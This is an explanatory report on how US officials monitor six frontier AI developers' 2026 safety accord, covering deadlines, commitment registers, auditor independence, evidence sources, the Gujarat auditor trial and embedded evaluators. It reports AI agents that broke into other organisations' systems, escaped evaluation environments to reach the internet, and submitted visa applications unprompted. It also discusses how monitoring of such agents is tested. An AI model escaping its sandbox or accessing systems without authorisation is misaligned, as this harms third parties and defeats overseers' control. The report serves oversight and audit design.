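# Government monitoring of frontier AI developers' safety commitments through recurring senior review

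## What recurring senior review is and who uses it now

In recurring senior review, senior government officials meet a company's leaders repeatedly and check each time how far the company has got with commitments it has already made to the government. In artificial intelligence, the companies are frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the commitments concern safety, such as promises to monitor models for dangerous behaviour or to let an outsider examine how well the monitoring works. Many are voluntary. If a court cannot enforce a commitment, the pressure to keep it has to come from elsewhere, and one possible source is an official who will ask about it again at the next meeting.

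A review has four steps. First, the parties state the commitment. Second, someone gathers evidence of what the company has done to keep it. Third, officials and company leaders meet to go through the evidence. Fourth, if the company has fallen short, it corrects the failure, and officials look at the correction at the next meeting.

Suppose a company has promised to hire an outside auditor for its safety controls. Stating the commitment means writing down what the auditor will examine and the deadline for signing the contract. The evidence is the contract or a letter from the auditor. At the meeting, officials may find that the contract covers only one of the company's models and ask for a dated plan to extend it. The order of the steps matters because a fault in an early step is hard to repair in a later one. For example, if officials never settled what the auditor was to examine, they have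 no grounds for calling the contract too narrow.

### Testing, inspection, audits and summits

Governments also test AI models before release, sometimes working with the same companies they review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government scrutinises frontier models before their public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Testing examines what a particular model can do, while senior review checks whether the company has done what it said it would. A company whose models all pass their tests can still fail a review, for example if it promised a board safety committee that has never met.

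Depending on the statute, a statutory inspector can demand documents or enter premises, and a company that refuses faces a penalty. In a voluntary review, officials see only what the company agrees to show them. The United States now has both legal and voluntary duties. Crowell & Moring point to a wave of state laws on transparency plans, incident reporting and, in Illinois, safety audits. A developer that skips an audit it promised to the White House has broken a promise, but it has not broken the law unless a statute also requires the audit.

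Recurring senior review is more closely related to auditing. An external auditor examines whether a company's controls exist and work, then reports its findings. It does not have to be a public body, and it does not bargain with the company over what happens next. Officials running a review can use the auditor's report as evidence. Without one, they are in a much weaker position because they depend on the company's own account of its progress, which nobody outside has checked.

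Leaders usually make promises at a summit, so there is nothing yet to check when it ends. The summit becomes the start of a review only if a later meeting returns to the same promises. American dealings with AI companies since 2023 have included many meetings of senior people, and whether each one counts as a review depends on whether anyone there was checking if companies had kept their promises.

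### The meetings and pledges of 2023

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and other White House officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, also attended, and President Biden joined briefly. MeriTalk, citing the White House's press release, reported that they discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate the systems' safety, and how to protect them from attackers. The chief executives committed to keep engaging with the administration, but MeriTalk's report mentions no date for further talks and nothing the companies were to bring to them.

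In July, seven companies gave the administration more definite, though voluntary, commitments on safe and trustworthy AI. Raimondo and Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, later convened additional companies, according to a White House fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Crowell & Moring dates this second round of pledges to September 2023.

Within about five months, the same senior officials had met with AI companies more than once, and the meetings had produced commitments. The later meeting added companies to the list of those that had made pledges, but the accounts do not describe officials asking the first seven what each had done since July. The meetings therefore resemble a recurring review only superficially. A government that wanted to know how well the companies kept their pledges would have needed some way to check.

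### The accord of September 29, 2026

Three years later, on September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the one-page document as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems.

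The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Several other executives came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft was one of the four companies at the May 2023 meeting, but a review of the accord's commitments does not currently cover Microsoft because it has not made any of them.

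The signatories promised what the accord terms four "layers of controls and audits". In substance, going by the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes, they are these:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls also have to keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
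2. An internal team. It makes sure that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. It carries out its own assessment of whether the controls, the monitoring and the detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company repairs what they find.

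Each layer monitors the ones beneath it, much as in a bank. But all four are inside the company or work under contract to it. The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers entitles government officials to read them. Officials who want to review progress have to arrange that separately.

The accord does contain a promise about meetings, and it is easy to misread. The companies agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", in the words that CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes. This is a commitment by the companies to meet and work out standards. It does not oblige them to report to the government at any interval. (It may also bring trouble of its own: Crowell & Moring warn of antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.)

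The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted in the text that it might make sense over time to turn the steps into laws or regulations. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported for Semafor, based on a single unnamed source, that the Meta chief executive began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. If the source is right, the commitments that officials now follow up began at least partly with one of the companies under review.

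### The task force

On October 4, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", the government task force that now follows up the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and then served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

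The wider membership is known only from press reports. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, drawing on reports of the charter, adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and lists the investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. These are senior people, and most of them also run a large department or agency or hold a White House office.

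Checking the companies' promises is only part of the task force's job, and perhaps not the largest part. It has 120 days to deliver a report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Its reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Clayton has said he expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk management. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority. Her objection matters for recurring review because a group that exists because a president announced it can stop meeting when he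 loses interest.

Clayton's first reported move was to arrange to meet the company heads himself. On October 8 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that he would meet Huang, Amodei, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a trip to Silicon Valley. Choi Won-jin (최원진), who relayed the story for the South Korean news site Newspim, describes the meetings as planned. A machine-written summary attached to the article describes them as already held, but it carries a warning about accuracy and is weak evidence that they took place. In an interview with CNBC on October 7, Clayton said he would make sure the industry kept its promises, and that the companies' controls had to satisfy the American people as well as the developers.

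The task force responded to an incident before its formal programme began. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and this prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In the same week, its four leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action" from AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The quoted warning names no penalty. It also concerns incidents, which companies must report as they happen, rather than the four layers of the accord.

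The task force has kept those two jobs separate. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted its charter, and according to Stan, Michael took on the reporting system that laboratories are to use to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took on a working group for the accord. That working group is the closest thing the task force has set up to an office for recurring senior review.

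The rest of the October 15 agenda was about policy. The task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection across agencies. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. NDTV's report mentions no companies attending, only an intention to engage with them later. On television the next day, Clayton said the group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord and staying in dialogue with the laboratories, as RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported. In the remarks RedState quotes, he did not say what the protocol contains.

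### The meeting of December 3

On December 3, members of the task force met the accord's signatories to discuss how the companies were carrying it out. This is the first meeting on record that fits the definition of a review. CNA, reporting a White House statement, lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the same six as in September, with Musk's AI business now listed as SpaceX. The two sides agreed on the end of December 2026 and the end of January 2027 as the first dates for putting the layers in place. They also discussed a matter unrelated to the four layers, repeating the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. Senior meetings tend to take up current business like this, which leaves less time for reviewing the commitments.

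It is unclear how senior the companies' representatives were. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the task force's chairs had reached the agreement with "AI company leaders", but the same passage and CNA's report also use the word "representatives". That could mean chief executives or heads of government affairs, who differ a good deal in what they can promise on the spot. None of these reports names anyone who attended for a company.

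Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, rather than with each firm separately. The evidence for this is weak, because Faisal's article appeared in a small online outlet and neither CNA nor Political Wire mentions the change. If true, it would matter because an industry group can pass on a common position but is badly placed to explain why one of its members is late.

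It is also unclear how often the two sides will meet. Coverage up to December 4, 2026 mentions no fixed schedule, monthly, quarterly or otherwise, and the reports of the December 3 meeting give no date for another. The companies do have a set of deadlines, and the task force has one of its own. If the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter on October 15, as Stan and Gold (2026) report in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force's report is due on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the companies' last deadline. A meeting in those twelve days would be the obvious time to ask who has done what. By early December nobody had announced one, or said whether the task force will keep meeting the companies after it submits its report.

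## Turning promises into items that can be checked

The accord the companies signed in September contained no dates. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for five tasks, which the White House set out in a statement that CNA quotes at length.

| Task for each company | Due |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
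| Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | January 31, 2027 |

Semafor, in the passage that Political Wire relays, counted "four central goals" rather than five, perhaps because the statement mentions the team and the auditor in the same sentence. Five is the better count for a review, since a company could form the team and still have no auditor.

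### Reading the December tasks closely

Press reports disagree about the roadmap. CNA describes it as a process for implementing controls, while The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) and Faisal add separate roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) has the fullest quotation. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a poor source for most purposes, but here it reproduces the whole sentence. The companies agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" that are to monitor models around "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity". CNA's shorter quotation matches Sputnik's, except that an ellipsis replaces the words about cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each company therefore has to announce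 one roadmap that covers both areas and includes dates, and a description of a process without dates would not be enough.

The September and December documents differ on whether the board committee has to meet or merely exist. In September the companies promised to "designate" a committee, in the text that The Western Journal quotes, and a company can do that by naming the members. In December the committee had to meet, with the company's compliance on the agenda. The December wording is the one to check because it is later and more specific, so naming a committee is not enough.

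The committee meeting also has the softest wording of the five tasks. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the date. Faisal applies the phrase to all the measures, but in CNA's quotations it applies only to the committee meeting. The companies "committed" to the standards and "agreed" to announce the roadmap. Sputnik's quotation of the roadmap sentence begins "They also agreed", which suggests that the White House had just used the same verb for the team and the auditor. A company whose committee has not met by February can say that it aimed to hold the meeting, but a company with no auditor on January 1 cannot use that defense.

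The White House named two of the "critical areas", but the word "including" leaves the list open, so Faisal's further claim that nobody has defined them is only partly right. The December sentence omits chemical threats, which the accord names. In September the companies also promised to monitor both the capabilities of their models (what they can do) and their alignment (whether they behave as intended). The December roadmap covers only alignment, which is a larger omission, because a model can behave exactly as its developer intended and still be capable of helping someone make a pathogen. The September promise still stands, but an official who worked only from the December roadmap would stop asking about capabilities.

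The auditor's job has changed in a similar way. The accord's auditor has to judge whether the controls work, whereas the December task is to hire one "to monitor model safety". A firm that tests a chatbot for harmful answers could plausibly claim to do that, but its tests wouldn't show the board whether the company would notice an agent breaking into someone else's network.

As Faisal points out, the companies have until December 31 to hire the auditor but no deadline for finishing an audit. They also have no deadline for getting the controls to work. The auditor and the roadmap are due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no standard to judge the controls against, and the board committee could meet to review compliance before the standards exist. The White House did not make clear whether the "minimum internal standards" are one minimum for all six companies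 or six separate ones. If each company writes its own, it can set the minimum at whatever it already does.

### What goes into a commitment register

Officials can close most of these gaps with a commitment register, a list in which every promise has its own entry. An entry opens with the promise in the exact words of the document it comes from, which guards against the kind of drift between September and December described above. Five fields follow:

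- The owner is one named person at the company who has the authority to get the work done and who answers for it at the review. "The safety team" is not an owner, because no one in particular has to explain a delay.
- The date is a calendar day. If the work has stages, each stage has its own.
- The test of completion is a statement that is plainly true or false on that day. Two officials who read the same papers should reach the same answer.
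- The evidence is the document, record or demonstration that the company has to produce to show that it has passed the test.
- The status rule fixes in advance how officials turn the evidence into a verdict, and who makes the decision.

The last field, the status rule, is the easiest to leave out. Without it, a company that has done half the work will call the item "on track", and officials who want a pleasant meeting may accept this. A workable rule needs at least four verdicts: met, partly met, missed and not shown. "Not shown" applies when a company says it has finished but produces no evidence, so that officials don't have to take its word for it or mark the item as missed, which might be unfair.

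The December 3 statement gives the wording and the dates. Someone still has to decide on the owners, tests, evidence and status rules, preferably before December 31, because a company can fairly object to a test it first hears of after the deadline.

### Activities, outputs and results

A clear test can still measure the wrong thing. Programme evaluators distinguish between activities, outputs and results. An activity is something people do, such as holding a meeting. An output is something the work produces, such as a contract or a written standard. A result is a change in what the promise was meant to improve. Here, that would mean models that no longer get into systems they aren't authorised to access, or controls that catch them when they try.

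An Australian case shows that an activity can be easy to check but may prove little. In May 2026 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, sent an open letter to industry about cyber resilience in the face of frontier AI. It required firms to table the letter at their boards and risk committees. Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* notes that this turned a general warning into a documented obligation with an audit trail. Anyone can check the minutes for the letter, but a board that tabled it without discussing it would still have complied.

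British rules come closer to requiring companies to report a result. Since January 1, 2026, companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code have had to publish a declaration by the board on whether their material controls were effective on the balance sheet date. If some were not, the annual report must describe the weaknesses and the repairs. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* notes that boards decide for themselves which controls are material, and that the external auditor does not have to audit the declaration, only to consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what the audit found. Even so, the board has to state whether the controls worked on a given day, which none of the five December tasks requires of a frontier developer.

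By this classification, the committee meeting is an activity, and the team, the auditor's contract, the roadmap and the standards are outputs. None of the five is a result. That is defensible for a first round of deadlines, since a company cannot audit controls before it has found an auditor, but it limits what reviewers can conclude from a good score.

### One entry in full: hiring the auditor

Six companies could buy six quite different services and all report the task "Hire an external auditor" as done. The accord contains no technical standards for what an auditor must test and does not name the auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*.

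The table below turns the task into six conditions. The last column separates what the companies have already promised from what officials would still have to ask for.

| Condition | What passes | Have the companies promised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed engagement | The company and the auditor have both signed a contract by December 31, 2026 | Yes, on December 3 |
| Scope | The contract covers controls, monitoring and detection for every frontier model in training, in testing, in internal use or on release | Partly: the accord covers training and deployment but has no list of models |
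| Access | The auditor can run the models itself and read full logs of what they did | No |
| Independence | The auditor did not design the controls, owns no stake in the company and earns the same fee whatever it finds | Partly: the accord has the word "independent" but no definition |
| Recipient of reports | The auditor sends its reports straight to the board committee, and its conclusions to the task force on the same day | Partly: the accord mentions only the committee |
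| First report | The auditor delivers it by April 30, 2027 | No |

The April date is an example. It gives the auditor three months after the standards fall due, which seems a reasonable time to check whether a company meets them.

The scope of an audit contract deserves the most attention, because a narrow contract would miss the places where recent failures happened. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from evaluation environments. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An auditor whose contract covered only released products would have had no reason to look at any of these incidents. Access to logs also matters,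 because an auditor who cannot read the record of what a model did has to rely on the company's summary, which can only contain what the company noticed.

In the remaining fields, the owner could be the company's chief risk officer, identified by name. The evidence would be the contract with the price blacked out, plus a letter from the auditor confirming its access and independence. The status might be "met" if the evidence supports every condition that has fallen due, "partly met" if the contract exists but a condition fails, "missed" if there is no signed contract on the due date, and "not shown" if the company reports a contract that officials have not seen.

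Suppose a company signs a contract on December 22 with an auditor who will test one released model for cybersecurity risks, see no logs, and report to the company's head of security. Under the White House's wording, the company has met its commitment to hire an external auditor, nine days before the deadline. The register would list the commitment as partly met, with gaps in scope, access and the recipient of reports. That is more useful to officials than a tick because they can bring three specific requests to the next meeting.

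The company can fairly object that it never promised access to logs, and officials cannot accuse it of breaking a promise it did not make. The register should therefore list agreed conditions separately from requested ones. A requested condition should count towards the verdict only once the company accepts it, and if the company refuses, the entry should record the refusal. There were also only 28 days between the December meeting and the first deadline, and a company in a hurry may sign whatever an auditor can offer. Officials could reasonably accept the signature in December and allow until the end of January to settle the terms on access and independence.

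People in the audit business have asked for rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both commentators have something to gain, since Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and the other is a working auditor. The worry about undercutting is still plausible, because if a company can satisfy a requirement by hiring any auditor, the cheapest contract will usually be the one that covers least. Publishing each audit's scope would let outsiders compare what companies have bought, but it would not show whether auditors report truthfully on the companies that pay them.

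### A perfect score with nothing changed

Five tasks for six companies make a grid of 30 entries. Eighteen are due on December 31 and the other twelve on January 31. Adding them up would give a total such as "28 out of 30", which would make an easy headline.

A company could score five out of five with the following steps. In December it retitles three of its existing safety staff as the internal team. It signs a contract with an auditor on December 30, with a first report due a year later. The next day it announces a roadmap that puts the technical controls into operation in 2028. In January it writes down its current practices and adopts them as its minimum standards. Its board committee meets on January 29, spends forty minutes on the accord, and notes that the company has complied. Every step is real, and none breaks the December wording. On February 1 an agent in a test environment gets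 onto the internet undetected, as it would have in November.

All six companies could do the same and fill the grid. The total's second weakness is that it gives every entry the same weight. If the two missing entries in "28 out of 30" were the auditors at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents have already broken into other companies' systems, the score would look excellent but the review would lack the most important evidence.

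The remedy is to add entries for results, which take more care to write. Testing a company's controls directly is fairer than counting incidents, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and its count may rise. The auditor plants forbidden actions in a test environment, such as attempts to reach an outside server, and records what share the company's monitoring catches and how quickly. A company that catches 40 per cent in April and 90 per cent in October has improved its monitoring, at least for the kinds of action the auditor planted.

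Guidance on internal control already pairs requirements with measurements. COSO, an American body that publishes a framework for internal control, sorts companies' uses of generative AI into eight types (COSO 2026). For each type it gives minimum expectations for controls and metrics that managers can monitor and auditors can use as evidence. One of the five authors works at Meta. COSO wrote for companies that use AI in their operations and financial reporting, so its particular controls will not transfer to a laboratory that trains frontier models, but the practice of pairing controls with metrics could. A "minimum internal standard" that arrives in January without a measurement will be hard to check in later months.

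### Precise items and broad ones

This precision has drawbacks. A company given a list of six conditions will tend to focus on meeting those six, even if its own engineers think the real danger lies elsewhere. An item that names a particular model or test may also become pointless once the company moves on to the next model. National Law Review raises a similar concern about regulation in general: companies have technical knowledge that officials may lack, and a framework that tried to prescribe every safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

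Broad promises stay relevant much longer. In the accord, the companies promised "robust" controls that ensure their technology "behaves as intended", and those words will apply to models that nobody has yet designed. They also let an official raise a danger that no one had listed in December. But a company can nearly always claim to have kept such a promise. The accord sets no number of break-ins that would show controls were not robust, so after any incident a company can reply that its controls were robust and that it has now made them more so.

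Australian regulators have used both approaches at once. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects boards to maintain enough AI literacy to set strategy and challenge management. This expectation addresses what matters most, but few boards will admit to falling short of it. The securities commission's letter required boards only to table it, which is easy to check but matters much less.

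The best arrangement for the accord is probably to keep the broad promise on the register and list precise, short-lived checks under it. Officials can be exact about people and paperwork, such as who signs, who receives the report and on what day, because these change slowly. They should be less specific about technique. An entry might require the auditor to choose its own tests and tell the task force what they are before running them. Each precise item would have an expiry date, so that someone has to decide at a later meeting whether it is still worth asking about.

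Officials then need to decide separately whether a company has kept the broad promise, since otherwise one that passes all five checks will consider the matter closed. That decision takes judgement, and companies will sometimes call it arbitrary. Officials can partly answer this complaint by recording their reasons and letting the company reply in the same entry. They cannot remove the judgement altogether, because no list of tests will anticipate everything that a model does six months later.

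## Gathering evidence before the meeting

Officials have to collect evidence for each entry in a commitment register before the meeting. It can come from six sources: the company's self-report on its progress, external audits of its controls, government tests of its models, the company's incident reports, outside evaluators working inside the company (which Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun to allow), and employees who occasionally come forward with concerns.

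| Source | Who controls access | Who pays | How late it arrives | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | The company | On the day officials ask for it | Anything the company missed or left out |
| External auditor | The company, through the contract | Usually the company | Months after the contract starts | Anything outside the contract's scope |
| Government test | The company supplies the model, and officials test it | Probably the government | Often before release | Whether the company has organised itself as it promised |
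| Incident report | The company | The company | Days or months after the event | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, on negotiated terms | The company or the evaluator's own funders | Months, for a published report | Whatever a small team has no time or permission to examine |
| Employee | The employee, within the company's confidentiality rules | Nobody, though the employee risks a job | At any time | Whether one person's view is typical |

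### How far a good report should move an official

Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a company has kept a particular commitment, and the company then reports that it is on track. The official can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how confident to be after the report.

Suppose companies have made 1,000 such commitments, and have kept 700 and broken 300. They report "on track" for 95 per cent of those they kept. They also report it for 80 per cent of those they broke, perhaps because a manager who is behind expects to catch up. The official therefore receives 665 true "on track" reports and 240 false ones. Suppose also that an outsider checks the same commitments and passes 90 per cent of the kept ones and 20 per cent of the broken ones.

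| Good news from | Commitments kept (700) | Commitments broken (300) | Chance that the good news is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 665 | 240 | 665 out of 905, about 73% |
| The outside checker | 630 | 60 | 630 out of 690, about 91% |

The formula for the first result is (0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80). The company's report raises the official's estimate by about three percentage points, and the outside check raises it by twenty-one. The outside check has more effect because it seldom passes a broken commitment, even though it is slightly worse than the company at recognising kept ones. When officials choose between sources, they should therefore ask how often each would report a broken commitment as kept.

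Bad news from the company is much more informative than good news. In this example, companies admit to being off track on 35 commitments that they keep and 60 that they break, so an admission cuts the official's confidence from 70 to about 37 per cent.

Repeated reports from the same source add less evidence than they seem to. If the same manager reports "on track" at four meetings in a row, the official still has only one person's opinion. The same problem arises when an auditor works from the company's summary instead of its records. If the company reports good news and a checker confirms it, the official's confidence rises from 73 per cent to about 93 per cent when the two make their mistakes independently, but doesn't rise at all when the checker has merely copied the company.

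### The Gujarat auditor trial

The rates in that example are illustrative. Measuring real ones requires checking the same facts twice, which economists did in a trial on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that resembles the one AI companies are now building. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. In the part of the system the trial covered, each factory chose and paid its own private auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

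The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, into a new system with four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor went to which plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
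- **Repeat checks.** Engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also checked plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. Those auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of all readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59 per cent over it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked in both systems, and they reported higher pollution where they did not depend on the client, so the improvement did not come simply from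 hiring more honest firms.

The paper's averages allow a rough Bayes calculation with real data. In the old system, about 56 per cent of readings were truly within the limit. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they must have passed about 65 per cent of the bad ones, so a pass raised the chance of compliance only from 56 to 66 per cent. In the new system they passed about 14 per cent of the bad readings, and a pass raised the chance from about 62 to 92 per cent. A pass from an outside auditor whom the client chooses and pays can be nearly as uninformative as the company's own report in the invented example.

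Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). A few exceptionally dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap. The cuts came mainly in water pollution and at the worst plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where they were just above the limit.

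The warning applies to frontier AI more readily than the remedy does. The six companies that signed the accord also choose their auditors, whom they must hire by December 31 and will presumably pay. A common fund would be simple to set up, since each company could pay in a fixed fee and have no say over which auditor receives it. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year. A new auditor may also need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting up is expensive, so the task force could assign qualified auditors by lot and keep each pairing for about two years.

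Repeat checks require a measurement that two competent people would make in the same way, such as the pollution in a water sample. "Robust controls" can't be measured like that, and the closest equivalent for an AI developer is the share of forbidden actions, planted as tests, that its monitoring catches. A second team could repeat a fifth of the auditor's tests unannounced, and a fund could pay auditors according to how closely the two sets of results matched.

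The researchers tested the four changes together, so officials who adopted only one could not count on the 80 per cent reduction. Truthful reports alone would not necessarily make companies behave better either, because the accord contains no penalty, whereas the Gujarat regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity.

### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US government. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The five companies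 include all six of the accord's signatories except Meta and Nvidia.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can find out what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing after release and in classified settings. NIST's announcement does not detail costs, though the government presumably pays its own testers.

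Under the voluntary scheme that Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, companies can also give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Testing is therefore one of the few sources of evidence available to officials before the public is exposed to a model. However, a company can offer a shorter period or no access at all.

Even a good test result does not resolve the organisational entries in the register. The result may also be hard to interpret because the testing framework is secret. A task force member told that a model "passed" may have to ask CAISI what the test involved.

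A company may use a model internally for months before it offers anyone outside a pre-release version. During that period, officials need somebody who can see what is happening inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The pledges cover only two of the six signatories, and the companies have carried them out differently.

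Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Faculty looks like a poor choice by that standard, even if its staff are good.

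Publication was harder to negotiate. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. The companies reasonably worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival, but how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

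On October 15 Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

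METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. An official told that "an independent evaluator" has reviewed something should therefore ask which tier the evaluator was in.

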